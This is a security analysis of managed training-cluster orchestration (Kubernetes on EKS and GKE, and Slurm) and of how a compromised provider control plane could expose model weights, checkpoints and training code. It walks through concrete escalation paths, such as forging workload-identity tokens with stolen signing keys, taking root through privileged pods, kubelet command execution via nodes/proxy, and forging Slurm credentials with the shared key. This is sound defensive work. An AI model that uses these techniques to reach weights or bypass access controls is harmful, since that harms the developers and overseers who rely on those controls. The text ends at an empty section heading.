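# Provider-operated orchestration of large AI training clusters: what a compromise would expose

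## Who runs which part of a managed training cluster

A training cluster is a group of computers that share a fast network and work together to train an AI model. Each computer usually holds several accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs or Amazon Trainium chips. AI developers rent much of this hardware from cloud providers, and often use software that the provider runs for them. That software starts training jobs, replaces faulty machines and connects the cluster to its storage. In this report, "the managed layer" means all the orchestration software around a cluster that the provider runs.

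A developer may reserve every accelerator in its cluster, so that no other customer's work runs there, and still depend on a managed layer that the provider builds the same way for everyone. An attacker who took control of that layer would gain whatever powers the provider had given it. Those powers depend on which parts of the cluster the provider runs and which the developer runs, and products called "managed" divide that work quite differently.

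### What an orchestrator does

A large training run divides one calculation among thousands of accelerators, which continually exchange partial results. If some are missing, the rest sit idle. So the developer needs software, called the orchestrator, that finds enough healthy machines, starts the job on all of them together, and repeats this when a machine breaks.

*How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a test in which Google ran a single cluster of 130,000 machines under Kubernetes, the most widely known orchestrator. The standard Kubernetes scheduler places one unit of work at a time, so Google added Kueue, a queueing tool that admits either a whole job or none of it. The cluster started 130,000 units in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Later in the test, Kueue evicted 39,000 running units in 93 seconds to make room for more important work. Google published these as performance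 figures, but they also show that whoever controls the orchestrator can stop work, or start different work, on tens of thousands of machines in a few minutes.

Hardware failures make automation even more necessary. *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), ZenML's secondhand summary of a talk by Anthropic and Google, reports that one failed virtual machine in a pool of 128 used to force a teardown of the whole pool, which could take hours to rebuild. A newer design replaces only the affected block of 16 and recovers in two to five minutes. This kind of repair requires software with standing permission to remove machines, admit new ones and restart the job on them, and an attacker would want the same permissions.

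Kubernetes runs programs packaged as containers. A user describes the state they want, such as a certain training program running on 4,000 machines. The control plane, which is the set of services that store this description and issue commands, brings the cluster to that state and keeps it there. Every read or change passes through one component, the API server. Kubernetes usually stores the cluster's state, including secrets such as passwords, in a database called etcd. On each worker node (a machine that runs the training job), an agent called the kubelet starts and stops containers on the API server's instructions. Kubernetes assigns work in pods, each made up of one or more containers placed together on one machine.

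Slurm comes from supercomputing. A user submits a job to a queue and requests a number of machines for a set time. The central controller, slurmctld, picks the machines when they become free, and an agent on each machine, slurmd, starts the job's processes. Slurm's designers built it from the start for jobs that span many machines, so it allocates a job's machines together by default. In both systems, an agent on every machine carries out a central controller's commands.

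### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. RAND (2024), the US research organization, made weights the subject of a report on AI security because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and research. Someone who steals them avoids paying for all of that. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and enough computing power. RAND estimated that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

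RAND also counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because frontier models take up terabytes and large transfers are easier to notice and block. The advantage is smaller inside a training cluster, where moving terabytes is routine. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published by Kazuya, is an automated summary and transcript of a conference talk by Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a speaker from Anthropic. According to the summary, Anthropic reached a throughput of 5,000 gigabytes a second from S3, Amazon's storage service. If that figure is right, a terabyte takes a fifth of a second. Size would hinder a thief mainly where the data has to leave the cluster's own network and storage.

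A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually together with the optimizer state, which is the running statistics that the training procedure keeps for each weight. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run so that a failure loses only the work since the last save. This leaves a series of nearly complete models in storage, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as one route to theft. A thief with a late checkpoint could run that version of the model, and could also continue training it if the checkpoint included the optimizer state.

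The third asset is training code, the programs and settings that define the model, prepare its data and run the training. It is far smaller than the weights, and far more employees need to read it. For both reasons it is harder to contain, and RAND left it out of the 2024 report.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. A compromised managed layer fits best under supply chain attacks, where RAND placed "services and equipment the organization uses" and vendors with access to information. But the categories overlap, because the attack on the provider could begin with an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a bribed employee. RAND's main warning is that strong defenses in one category do not make up for weak ones in another,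 since each category can offer an independent path to the weights.

The list is based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, who also helped score how feasible each attack was for different attackers. The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on supply chain attacks. The scores for supply chain attacks, the category that matters most to a customer of a managed service, therefore deserve more caution than the rest.

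RAND used these scores and further consultation to derive five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level means that a system can probably withstand a certain class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of these attacker classes, with a rough budget for each.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Approximate scale of the operation |
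|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
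| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable. RAND defines each level separately from the measures it lists for that level, and experts disagreed more about the measures for higher levels.

RAND observed that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. For a small developer, this is probably a decisive reason to rent orchestration, because a large provider will patch and monitor a control plane better than a few engineers with other duties. The case for renting is weaker at SL4 and SL5. A state that can spend a year and $10 million on one operation may find a provider with many valuable customers a better target than any single customer. The developer's own precautions also do not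 make the provider's software more secure, so anything that software can reach is no more secure than the provider.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, an asset the 2024 report had set aside. They define these as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether in code, in documents or in a researcher's head. They report that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms. Their framework has 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and five insight security levels aimed at the same five classes of attacker as in the 2024 report.

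A thief can use stolen weights at once but gets only one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are therefore strategically more valuable than any single model.

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through people: careless conversation, bribery and former employees. A thief who wants a training method has many easier places to look than a cloud provider's control plane, whereas complete weights exist in relatively few places, and the training cluster is necessarily one of them. But the cluster also has to hold the training code in a form that runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only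 at level 2. That distinction is hard to maintain on a worker node, because an attacker with full control of the machine can read both.

### The division of labor

Calling a training cluster "managed" does not establish whose systems each part runs on or who administers it. Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a service for long training runs on large clusters, is an example. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod introduces Amazon EKS support* explains that the customer's administrator creates the cluster, and the HyperPod service then fully manages it, checking the machines and replacing faulty ones. Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), AWS's managed Kubernetes, can do the orchestration. However, AWS's *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Amazon EKS* refers to "user-managed orchestration" through the EKS control plane, and tells customers to restrict access to the API server and secure outbound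 network traffic themselves. Both descriptions are fair, since AWS runs the control plane and maintains the machines, while the customer decides what to run on them and who gets access.

According to the same AWS documentation, each HyperPod cluster of worker nodes is paired with exactly one EKS control plane through cross-account network interfaces, which connect different cloud accounts. Some of these products place components in a service-owned account, which belongs to the provider and which the customer cannot administer.

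The table compares HyperPod with other common products. AWS's pages support the row for HyperPod with EKS. The other rows describe each product's general design, but not every cell has been checked against the provider's documentation, so a buyer should confirm them before relying on them.

| Product | Controller | Worker nodes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPod with EKS | AWS hosts and runs the Kubernetes control plane; the customer governs access to it | The HyperPod service creates, checks and replaces them; the customer can log in | AWS hosts it; the customer chooses and configures it |
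| HyperPod with Slurm | slurmctld runs on a machine inside the HyperPod cluster; the customer administers it | As above | As above |
| AWS Parallel Computing Service (PCS) | AWS hosts and runs slurmctld | Virtual machines in the customer's account | AWS file systems in the customer's account |
| Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) | Google hosts and runs the control plane | Virtual machines in the customer's project; Google administers more of them in Autopilot mode | Google storage services that the customer configures |
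| Azure Kubernetes Service | Microsoft hosts and runs the control plane | Virtual machines in the customer's subscription | Azure storage services that the customer configures |
| Azure CycleCloud, with Slurm | The customer normally installs and runs both in its own subscription | Virtual machines in the customer's subscription | Azure storage services that the customer configures |
| CoreWeave's Kubernetes service | CoreWeave hosts and runs the control plane | CoreWeave's physical machines, which it monitors and repairs | CoreWeave storage services that the customer configures |

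The products range from customer-operated to mostly provider-operated. Microsoft writes CycleCloud, a tool for creating and running clusters on Azure, and the customer operates it. A version hosted by Microsoft would move the controller to the provider's side, so a customer should check which it is buying. PCS splits a Slurm cluster, with the controller on AWS's side and the machines on the customer's. With HyperPod on EKS, AWS runs the control plane and also maintains the machines it controls. Even a customer that operates everything itself depends on the supplier for updates, and in every case the provider owns the physical hardware.

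A single product can span much of the range too. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, an AWS architect describes the options for EKS worker nodes, from groups that customers run entirely themselves to a mode in which AWS manages the machines and the supporting software. Customers have less choice over the control plane. AWS places its API servers and etcd in a private network and gives the customer an address for reaching them. A second AWS speaker says that the company runs "tens of millions of clusters" on its standard etcd design. That uniformity has helped AWS make the design reliable, but it also means that a flaw could affect a great many customers at once.

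According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters*, Autopilot, the mode in which Google manages the most, is available only for clusters of up to 5,000 nodes. Larger training clusters, up to the supported limit of 65,000 nodes, must use Standard mode, in which Google still runs the control plane but leaves more of the worker nodes' administration to the customer.

### Which frontier developers use managed Kubernetes

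The clearest public case is Anthropic, which uses managed Kubernetes from two providers. AWS states in *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* (July 2025) that Anthropic runs its Claude models on EKS and operates some of the largest EKS clusters in production, with both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Amazon's Nova model team uses EKS with HyperPod for training jobs that span thousands of nodes.

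According to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025), one cluster can hold at most 1.6 million Trainium chips or 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out to 16 Trainium chips or 8 GPUs per node. AWS does not say how large Anthropic's clusters are.

Google Cloud's conference session listing, *How Anthropic uses GKE and TPUs to scale resilient AI*, confirms that Anthropic uses GKE. According to ZenML, Anthropic has replaced the standard scheduler with its own, which decides where each job runs. Another Anthropic component then requests a "slice", a set of TPUs wired together for one job, and Google's slice controller forms it. According to Google Cloud, that controller runs inside the GKE control plane. Kazuya's summary says Anthropic also uses a scheduler of its own on EKS.

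A developer that runs its own scheduler takes back only the scheduling decision from the provider. In Kubernetes, that decision still has to pass through the API server, which the provider runs, before any machine acts on it. An attacker who controlled the API server could ignore Anthropic's scheduler and give the worker nodes different instructions.

Google publishes larger cluster sizes than AWS but names fewer customers. Massri and Różacki write that numerous customers already run clusters of 20,000 to 65,000 nodes, and they expect demand to settle at around 100,000. The 130,000-node cluster was an experiment at twice the supported size. *What's new in GKE at Next '26* (Bradstock and Singh, April 2026) announced "hypercluster", in which one control plane manages a million chips on 256,000 nodes in several regions. It was then open only to selected customers. Bradstock and Singh add that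 all of GKE's 50 largest customers run AI workloads on it, "including the largest frontier model builders", but they do not name these builders, and an AI workload may mean serving a finished model to users rather than training one.

Both companies sell these services, and both present a single enormous cluster as less work than many small ones, which it surely is for a developer's engineers. Separate clusters have a security advantage that neither company dwells on. Each has its own API server, so an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others. A customer loses that protection for all the machines it puts into one Hypercluster. Bradstock and Singh answer that special hardware keeps weights sealed even from Google's administrators, a claim that needs separate examination.

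The chip totals announced for Anthropic do not show how many Kubernetes clusters the chips form or who runs the control planes. Google Cloud (2025) promised Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs, and Anthropic (2026) has since signed for several gigawatts more from 2027. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) put Rainier at 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025. EKS probably orchestrates at least part of Rainier, since Anthropic runs Claude on EKS with the same type of chip, but AWS's July 2025 account of Anthropic's use of EKS does not mention Rainier. The AWS and Google posts on very large clusters do not name OpenAI, Meta or xAI as users, so they do not show what a compromised provider could reach in those companies' clusters.

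## How a managed Kubernetes control plane commands the machines

On both GKE and EKS, each cluster has its own control-plane machines, so customers do not share an API server. According to Google Cloud's *Control plane security*, each of Google's machines serves only one cluster. AWS's *EKS Control Plane* describes at least two API server machines per cluster, with etcd spread across three data center zones. Customers cannot log in to their own API server and depend on the provider to keep attackers out of it.

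How much an attacker could do in the control plane depends on what checks a request must pass before it starts a process, and on which machines run those checks.

### From submission to running process

Suppose a researcher submits a training job that needs 500 machines and resumes from a checkpoint in a storage bucket. The job runs in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) called "pretraining". Its pods use a service account (an identity for programs) called "trainer".

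The researcher's computer first opens an encrypted connection to the API server. The API server presents a certificate, and the researcher's software checks who signed it to confirm it has reached the real server. The API server then checks who is calling, which is called authentication. The Kubernetes documentation lists several acceptable proofs, including client certificates and signed tokens. The API server tries each configured method in turn and rejects the request if none succeeds. Kubernetes keeps no list of users, so it accepts whatever name the successful method supplies. On EKS, people usually prove who they are through AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that decides who may do what in an AWS account. The cluster therefore trusts IAM at this step, along with anyone able to issue a valid certificate or token.

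The API server then authorizes the request by comparing the user's name, the action and the object with its policies. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators write roles such as "may create jobs in pretraining" and assign them to users or service accounts, so authorization depends on the people who write the roles. However, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, members of a built-in group called system:masters bypass RBAC entirely, and administrators cannot remove their powers by deleting role assignments.

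Admission control examines what the job contains, which authorization does not. It is a set of modules that can read, change or reject the submitted object. If any module rejects the object, the request fails. A developer might use admission control to refuse container images from unapproved sources, or containers configured to control the host machine. Whoever configures these modules decides what may run. The modules have no effect on requests that only read data.

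If the job passes, the API server checks that it is well formed and writes it to etcd. A controller then reads the job and creates 500 pods, and a scheduler picks a machine for each one. Both record their decisions through the API server, authenticating with their own certificates.

On each chosen machine, the kubelet receives the new pod's definition from the API server. It fetches the container image, obtains the secrets and storage named in the definition, and starts the containers. The kubelet and the API server verify each other's identity, but the kubelet receives no signature from the researcher to compare with the pod's contents. All the checks on the researcher's request took place on the provider's machines, so the kubelet cannot distinguish a pod that passed them from one that a compromised API server fabricated.

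The API server also opens connections to the kubelets to fetch logs and run commands inside running containers. Engineers use these connections to debug stalled jobs. Whoever controls the API server could use them to run commands in the training job's container, where the weights are accessible.

### The keys that carry authority

These identity checks depend on digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A thief who copies the private key can sign statements that look just as genuine. Kubernetes' *PKI certificates and requirements* lists the keys a cluster needs.

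The cluster certificate authority (CA) signs the certificates that identify the API server, the kubelets, the scheduler and sometimes administrators. Each certificate contains its holder's name and groups. Someone with the CA's private key could sign a certificate for any user or component, or one that puts its holder in the system:masters group.

The service-account signing key signs the tokens that pods use to identify themselves. Someone who held the key could impersonate any program in the cluster, including the training job.

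The API server also has a client certificate for connecting to kubelets. With that certificate and its private key, an attacker who could reach a kubelet over the network could run commands in every container on its machine. In the standard layout, the certificate belongs to the system:masters group, so it would also give the attacker full control of the API server. Kubeadm, a common installation tool, puts it in a different group with equally broad powers, but administrators can revoke those powers.

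etcd has a CA of its own. The Kubernetes project's guide to API server bypass risks explains that etcd has no widely accepted system of permissions. Any certificate that etcd accepts, typically even one intended only for health checks, lets its holder read and change the whole cluster state, and admission control and Kubernetes' audit log do not cover such access.

By default, Google holds the root keys of a GKE cluster, but its documentation gives two accounts of where they are kept. Google Cloud's *Cluster trust* states that an internal service manages the cluster CA's "non-exportable" root keys, and that the CA would stay safe even if an attacker compromised the cluster's API server. *Control plane security* also mentions the internal service, but adds that Google distributes these root keys to the metadata of the virtual machines that run the API server. A virtual machine's metadata is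 the settings it can read about itself.

If the keys stay inside the internal service, an attacker on the control-plane machine could at most request certificates while the intrusion lasted, but if the machine can read the keys, the attacker could copy them and go on signing certificates afterwards. *Cluster trust* uses almost the same sentence about metadata for a different key, the root key of the CA that protects access to etcd. One of the pages may be out of date or confuse the two keys, but a customer should ask Google which account is right.

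According to both pages, each cluster has its own CA, so stealing one cluster's key does not give access to another. Customers who suspect a theft can replace the cluster CA themselves, but they cannot trigger a replacement of the etcd certificates, which Google manages and which can last 30 years. GKE limits the danger from a stolen etcd key by accepting etcd client connections only from within the control-plane machine. Google also offers customers the option of holding the cluster's signing keys themselves.

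### How a cluster's signature can open a storage bucket

The training job needs credentials for its storage. A developer could copy a long-lived cloud key into the cluster, but anyone able to read the cluster's secrets could then take it. To avoid this, the developer can use workload identity, configuring the cloud's identity system to exchange tokens signed by the cluster for short-lived credentials.

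Suppose the trainer account may use an IAM role that can read the checkpoint bucket in S3. A trust policy attached to the role states which tokens AWS should accept. A simplified policy from KodeKloud, a training site, names one cluster and one service account in one namespace. The exchange then takes place as follows:

1. Kubernetes issues a signed token for the trainer account and mounts it in the pod, as AWS's *Diving into IAM Roles for Service Accounts* describes.
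2. The training program sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service.
3. AWS verifies the signature. According to AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts*, EKS publishes each cluster's public signing keys so that outside systems can do this.
4. If the token also matches the trust policy, AWS returns temporary credentials, and the program reads the checkpoint from S3.

Nothing in this exchange proves that the pod exists, so someone who held the signing key could produce an equally valid token on another computer. Anyone who can read the cluster's state can find the names the token must contain. AWS would return credentials for the bucket, and the thief could download the weights without starting a pod or touching a worker node. Monitoring of the worker nodes and the cluster's network would not detect the download. The size of the weights, which RAND counted as an advantage for the defender,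 would help only if someone was monitoring traffic out of the bucket.

An attacker who can write to the API server may not need to steal the key, because Kubernetes lets users with the right permission request tokens for existing service accounts.

GKE uses a similar exchange, in which the API server signs the token and Google's Security Token Service accepts it. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* warns that if two clusters in the same Google Cloud project use the same names for a namespace and a service account, Google's identity system treats the two service accounts as one identity by default. If a developer reused the names in a small test cluster in the same project as its training cluster, an attacker who took over the test cluster's control plane could read the training cluster's checkpoints. Google recommends separate projects or distinct names, and a developer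 can also add conditions that limit access to a specific cluster.

The link can also cross providers, because Google Cloud accepts outside Kubernetes clusters as sources of identity. A developer could train on one company's cluster and keep checkpoints in another company's storage. The storage company would then rely on the cluster's provider to protect the signing key.

Several things limit what a thief could do with the key:

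- **The role's permissions.** The thief gets only what the job's role allows. A role restricted to one run's checkpoints does not expose the developer's other models. But a job that must resume after failures has to be able to read its own checkpoints, so the developer cannot remove that permission altogether.
- **Time.** Google's access tokens last an hour by default, and EKS replaces the private signing key every seven days. A copied EKS key becomes useless once the matching public key expires. This does little against an attacker who remains in the control plane and can use each new key.
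- **Network rules.** A bucket policy can refuse requests from outside the developer's network. The thief would then need a foothold inside it, which an attacker able to create pods already has. Google Cloud notes that VPC Service Controls, its product for drawing a boundary around cloud resources, does not enforce access control on requests between boundaries that use these identities.
- **Logs.** AWS's CloudTrail service can record both the token exchange and, if the customer turns this on, reads from the bucket. The entries would name the training job's role, so an investigator would have to notice an unfamiliar address or an unusual volume of reads.

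Even with these weaknesses, workload identity is safer than storing permanent keys in the cluster, because anyone who stole those keys could use them without a signing key.

### Four positions of control

"Access to the control plane" can mean different things, so the table separates four positions an attacker might hold. An attacker who holds one can often use it to gain another.

| Position | What it yields | Most direct route to the weights | Main limits |
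|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cluster state | Job definitions, names of accounts and storage, and any secrets the attacker may read | A stored password or cloud key | No permanent credentials in the cluster; roles that exclude secrets |
| Writing to the API server | New pods, with access to the secrets, storage and service accounts of each permitted namespace; often root on worker nodes | A pod that reads the checkpoint bucket | Narrow roles; admission policy |
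| Holding the signing keys | The ability to pose as any user or program in the cluster, possibly from outside it | A token exchanged for access to the bucket | Network rules; prompt replacement of keys |
| Controlling the control-plane machine | The API server's decrypted data, credentials and power over every worker node | Commands in the training container, or access to the bucket | Protections that do not depend on the control plane |

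An attacker who can only read cluster state does not get the weights directly, because developers keep them in storage and in the memory of worker nodes rather than in etcd. The danger is that cluster state includes credentials. According to Kubernetes' RBAC guide, permission to list secrets reveals their contents, just as permission to open them individually does. Older service-account tokens, which Kubernetes used to store as secrets, do not expire. If one of the secrets is an administrator's credential, the attacker can use it to change the cluster as well as read its state.

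Write access normally amounts to root access on the worker nodes, which means unlimited control of those Linux machines. A pod's definition can specify privileged mode or access to the host's files, and the kubelet, which usually runs as root, starts the pod with those powers. A user who is allowed to create any kind of pod can therefore take over a worker node by defining a pod with those powers. On a training machine, this gives them access to the weights in memory and the training code.

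Admission policy can prevent this. Kubernetes defines two sets of rules, Baseline and Restricted, that forbid the more dangerous features, and an administrator can apply them to each namespace. Some permissions can let users get around these rules. Users who can edit a namespace's labels may be able to choose a looser policy for it, and those who can create storage volumes of any type can map the host's files into a pod. Some users can also grant themselves more powerful roles. A cluster-wide administrator can do all of these things, so admission policy restrains researchers with limited accounts much better than someone who has stolen an administrator's account. It does not restrain someone who controls the API server, because the API server applies the policy.

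Clusters that restrict privileged pods also need exceptions, because drivers for accelerators, networks and storage commonly have to run in such pods. An attacker who can write to the namespaces where these drivers run can use the same exceptions.

Even a strict policy protects the machine but not the checkpoints. Permission to create pods in a namespace also gives access to the secrets, storage volumes and service accounts there. An attacker could start an unprivileged pod in "pretraining" under the trainer account, satisfy the Restricted rules and still read the checkpoint bucket. So Kubernetes' RBAC guide advises separating resources by namespace and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. A developer that runs its most valuable training job in the same namespace as everyday experiments gives all its experimenters a way to reach those weights.

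Stolen signing keys are less powerful than control of the machine in one respect, because their holder still has to send requests to a working API server or cloud service, which may log them. But if the provider removes an intruder and rebuilds the control plane without replacing the keys, the intruder can use them to return with a valid identity.

An attacker who controls the control-plane machine can alter the API server so that it skips authorization and admission. The customer's audit log then becomes unreliable too, because the API server writes it. From there the attacker can obtain root on the worker nodes, where some activity need not appear in the API server. For example, a kubelet can be configured to start "static pods" from files on its own machine, and it runs them even when admission control rejects them. Kubernetes recommends enabling static pods only on machines that need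 them.

### What encryption of etcd protects

Kubernetes writes cluster state to etcd as plain text unless the control plane's operators configure encryption. According to Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest*, they can keep the encryption key in a file on the control-plane machine. Encryption with a local key protects the data if someone steals only the database, but an intruder on the machine can read the key as well.

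Envelope encryption is stronger. The API server encrypts each record with a data key, and a separate key management service protects the data keys with a master key that never enters the cluster. A thief with a copy of etcd would also need access to that service to read the records. AWS's *Default envelope encryption for all Kubernetes API Data* states that EKS does this for every cluster on Kubernetes 1.28 or later. The customer can use a master key that AWS owns or supply a customer-managed one. CoreWeave's Kubernetes service does the same with Vault, a program for storing secrets, and keeps the keys outside the cluster.

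Encrypting the records in etcd protects against stolen disks, leaked backups and intruders who reach etcd but not the API server. It does not stop someone who controls a running API server, because the server decrypts the records to do its work, so the attacker can read them without breaking the encryption or stealing the master key. The server also returns readable data to any user with permission, and AWS notes that backup software working through the API receives decrypted data too.

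AWS says its Nitro hardware prevents any person or system from accessing the memory of the control-plane machines. This helps stop AWS staff from reading the memory from outside, but it would not stop malicious code running inside the API server, which uses that memory in normal operation.

Disabling a customer-managed key is also a slow way to cut off an intruder. When the API server starts, it creates a secret, keeps it in memory, and derives its data keys from it. AWS says that disabling the master key has no immediate effect on the API server. The next time the server restarts, it fails to start without the key, and the customer loses the use of the control plane. In an emergency, the customer would do better to revoke the job's access to the bucket.

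The encryption of etcd does not cover checkpoints. AWS says this encryption does not apply to data on worker nodes or their attached disks.

### Flaws in Kubernetes itself

The powers described so far are part of Kubernetes' normal design. Two recent disclosures concern differences between what administrators thought they had permitted and what the permissions allowed.

The "nodes/proxy" permission gives broad access to the kubelet's own interface. Monitoring tools often have the read-only form so they can collect measurements from every machine. In January 2026 the security researcher Helton reported that the read-only form also allows its holder to run commands inside containers. The permission the kubelet requires depends on how a connection opens. Some interactive connections open with the same kind of request used to read data, so the kubelet checks only for permission to read.

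The attacker starts with an account that has this permission and a network path to the kubelets, perhaps through a compromised monitoring tool. The attacker can then run commands in any pod on the machines within reach, which on a training cluster would include the container that holds the weights. Kubernetes' audit log does not record these commands, because they go directly to the kubelet. Helton found 69 Helm charts (packages that administrators use to install software on Kubernetes) that used the permission, some of them only when the administrator turned on certain options. The charts included monitoring packages from AWS, Datadog and Elastic.

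Helton had reported the problem privately on November 1, 2025. On January 23 the Kubernetes Security Team replied that the behavior was "working as intended" and would not get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky but argued that adding a second check for this case would mean changing both the kubelet and the API server, an approach it called "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need nodes/proxy. Helton published on January 26, and two days later the maintainers strengthened the warnings in their documentation.

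The best supported of Helton's several objections to the team's position is that Kubernetes had already fixed the same kind of mistake elsewhere. After its standard command-line tool changed its default connection type, the API server began letting users with only read permission open a command session in a pod. Kubernetes v1.35 fixed this by always requiring create permission as well. It is hard to see why the behavior was a fault in the API server but intended in the kubelet, even if the kubelet is harder to change.

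Helton's demonstration also does not establish the claim that the same command succeeds or fails depending on whether it goes through the API server or directly to the kubelet, because Helton used a different type of request on each route. When Helton sent the kubelet the type of request that the API server had rejected, the kubelet rejected it too.

The narrower permissions became a permanent part of Kubernetes in v1.36, released in April 2026. In the announcement, Kubernetes (2026) described nodes/proxy as "effectively a node-level superuser capability". A monitoring tool can now read measurements without permission to run commands. But the old permission still works, so upgrading does not protect a cluster until someone replaces the existing grants. Software that needs to run commands through the kubelet still has to use nodes/proxy, an objection Helton had raised.

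A customer of a managed service can find the accounts that hold nodes/proxy, switch to packages that use the narrower permissions, and restrict which machines may connect to the kubelets. It cannot remove the API server's own access, which the maintainers kept in v1.36 because the control plane needs it to fetch logs and run commands. The narrower permissions therefore reduce the damage from a compromised monitoring tool but do not limit an attacker who controls the API server.

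## How managed Slurm and CycleCloud command the machines

The machines in a Slurm cluster normally all share one secret key, whereas each Kubernetes component has its own certificate. Anyone who obtains the Slurm key can pose as any user. A provider that runs Slurm's controller has to hold this key. Every worker node also has a copy, which makes the key harder to protect than a Kubernetes cluster's signing keys.

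### From submission to running process

Suppose the researcher from the Kubernetes example submits the same 500-machine job to a Slurm cluster. They connect to a login node, a machine where users prepare their work, and submit a script with a Slurm command.

The command has to prove which user is running it. In many clusters, it does this with a credential from MUNGE, a small authentication program on the same machine. MUNGE gets the user's numeric ID (UID) and group ID (GID) from the operating system, writes them into the credential, and seals it with the cluster's key. The command then sends the credential and the script to slurmctld, and the copy of MUNGE on the controller's machine checks the seal with the same key.

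If the seal is valid, slurmctld checks that the user may use the requested queue and machines, then adds the job to the queue. Once 500 machines are free, it allocates them and sends a launch instruction with a job credential to slurmd. The script starts on the first machine, and a second Slurm command inside it launches the training program on all 500. On each machine slurmd, which normally runs as root, starts a helper process that switches to the researcher's UID before running the program. From then on, ordinary Linux permissions determine which files the job can open.

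A UID therefore has to identify the same person on every machine. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, tells administrators to synchronize users and groups across the cluster. Many sites do this with a central directory, and whoever controls that directory could give an intruder's account the UID that owns the checkpoints.

Like the kubelet, slurmd receives no proof from the researcher. It checks the job credential, but the controller, slurmctld, issues that credential, so an attacker who controls slurmctld can start any program on any worker node as any user. The attacker can probably also get root on those nodes, because Slurm's configuration can name scripts that slurmd runs as root before each job, and in a "configless" cluster the worker nodes fetch their configuration from the controller.

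### One key for the whole cluster

SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two ways to seal credentials, MUNGE and a method that SchedMD built into Slurm in version 23.11. Both require a shared key on the controller, the accounting server, every worker node and the machines from which users submit jobs.

Slurm's own method uses an algorithm called HMAC-SHA256. The sender combines the message with the key to calculate a short tag:

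tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, message)

The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match. This requires the key, which would also let the receiver calculate a tag for a message of its own. Every machine that can check a Slurm credential can therefore forge one. A Kubernetes worker node checks certificates with a public key, so it cannot forge them.

Ordinary researchers cannot read the key, because administrators store it in a file that only root and a special account can open. But an intruder who gets root on a single worker node can read it and pose as any user to the scheduler. By posing as the user who runs the training job, the intruder could start a job that reads that user's checkpoints. Worse, by posing as root, the intruder could run programs as root across the cluster, unless an administrator has disabled root's jobs. A developer that lets researchers become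 root on their own worker nodes, perhaps to install software, in effect gives them the same power.

The key is less useful outside the cluster. Its holder needs a network connection to Slurm's services, and cloud identity systems do not ordinarily accept Slurm credentials in exchange for storage access. Unlike a thief with a Kubernetes signing key, a thief with a Slurm key would normally have to run a job on a worker node and use the storage access available there, which leaves an entry in Slurm's job records.

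Replacing a stolen key can interrupt work, because machines with different keys reject each other's messages. Since version 24.05, Slurm's own authentication method has accepted a file with several keys and expiry dates, so administrators can introduce a new key without restarting the whole cluster at once.

Delivering the key to new machines is also awkward. In *How to get started with auth/slurm?*, a question to SchedMD, Nielsen (2024) objected that the instruction to distribute a key file made no sense for a configless cluster. A new machine needs the key before it can prove its identity to slurmctld, so another system has to supply it. In a rented cluster, the software that creates the machines usually does this, so an attacker who controls that software can also obtain the key.

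### Tokens for the REST interface

Programs such as a job-submission website can also send requests to Slurm over the network through its REST interface. They identify themselves with JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed statements that name a user and an expiry time. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* warns that the ability to create these tokens is "the power of root on a cluster", because the signer chooses which user a token names.

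By default, a token lasts 30 minutes. Users can create tokens for themselves unless an administrator forbids it, while root and Slurm's administrative account can create them for anyone. The short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token but does little against someone who has the signing key and can make another.

A site can instead let an outside identity service, such as Amazon Cognito or Microsoft's Entra ID, sign the tokens. Slurm then needs only the service's public key, so an intruder on the controller's machine cannot copy the signing key. This protects only the REST interface, because the cluster's machines still use the shared key among themselves. The developer must also trust the identity service, which can sign a token for any user.

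### AWS Parallel Computing Service

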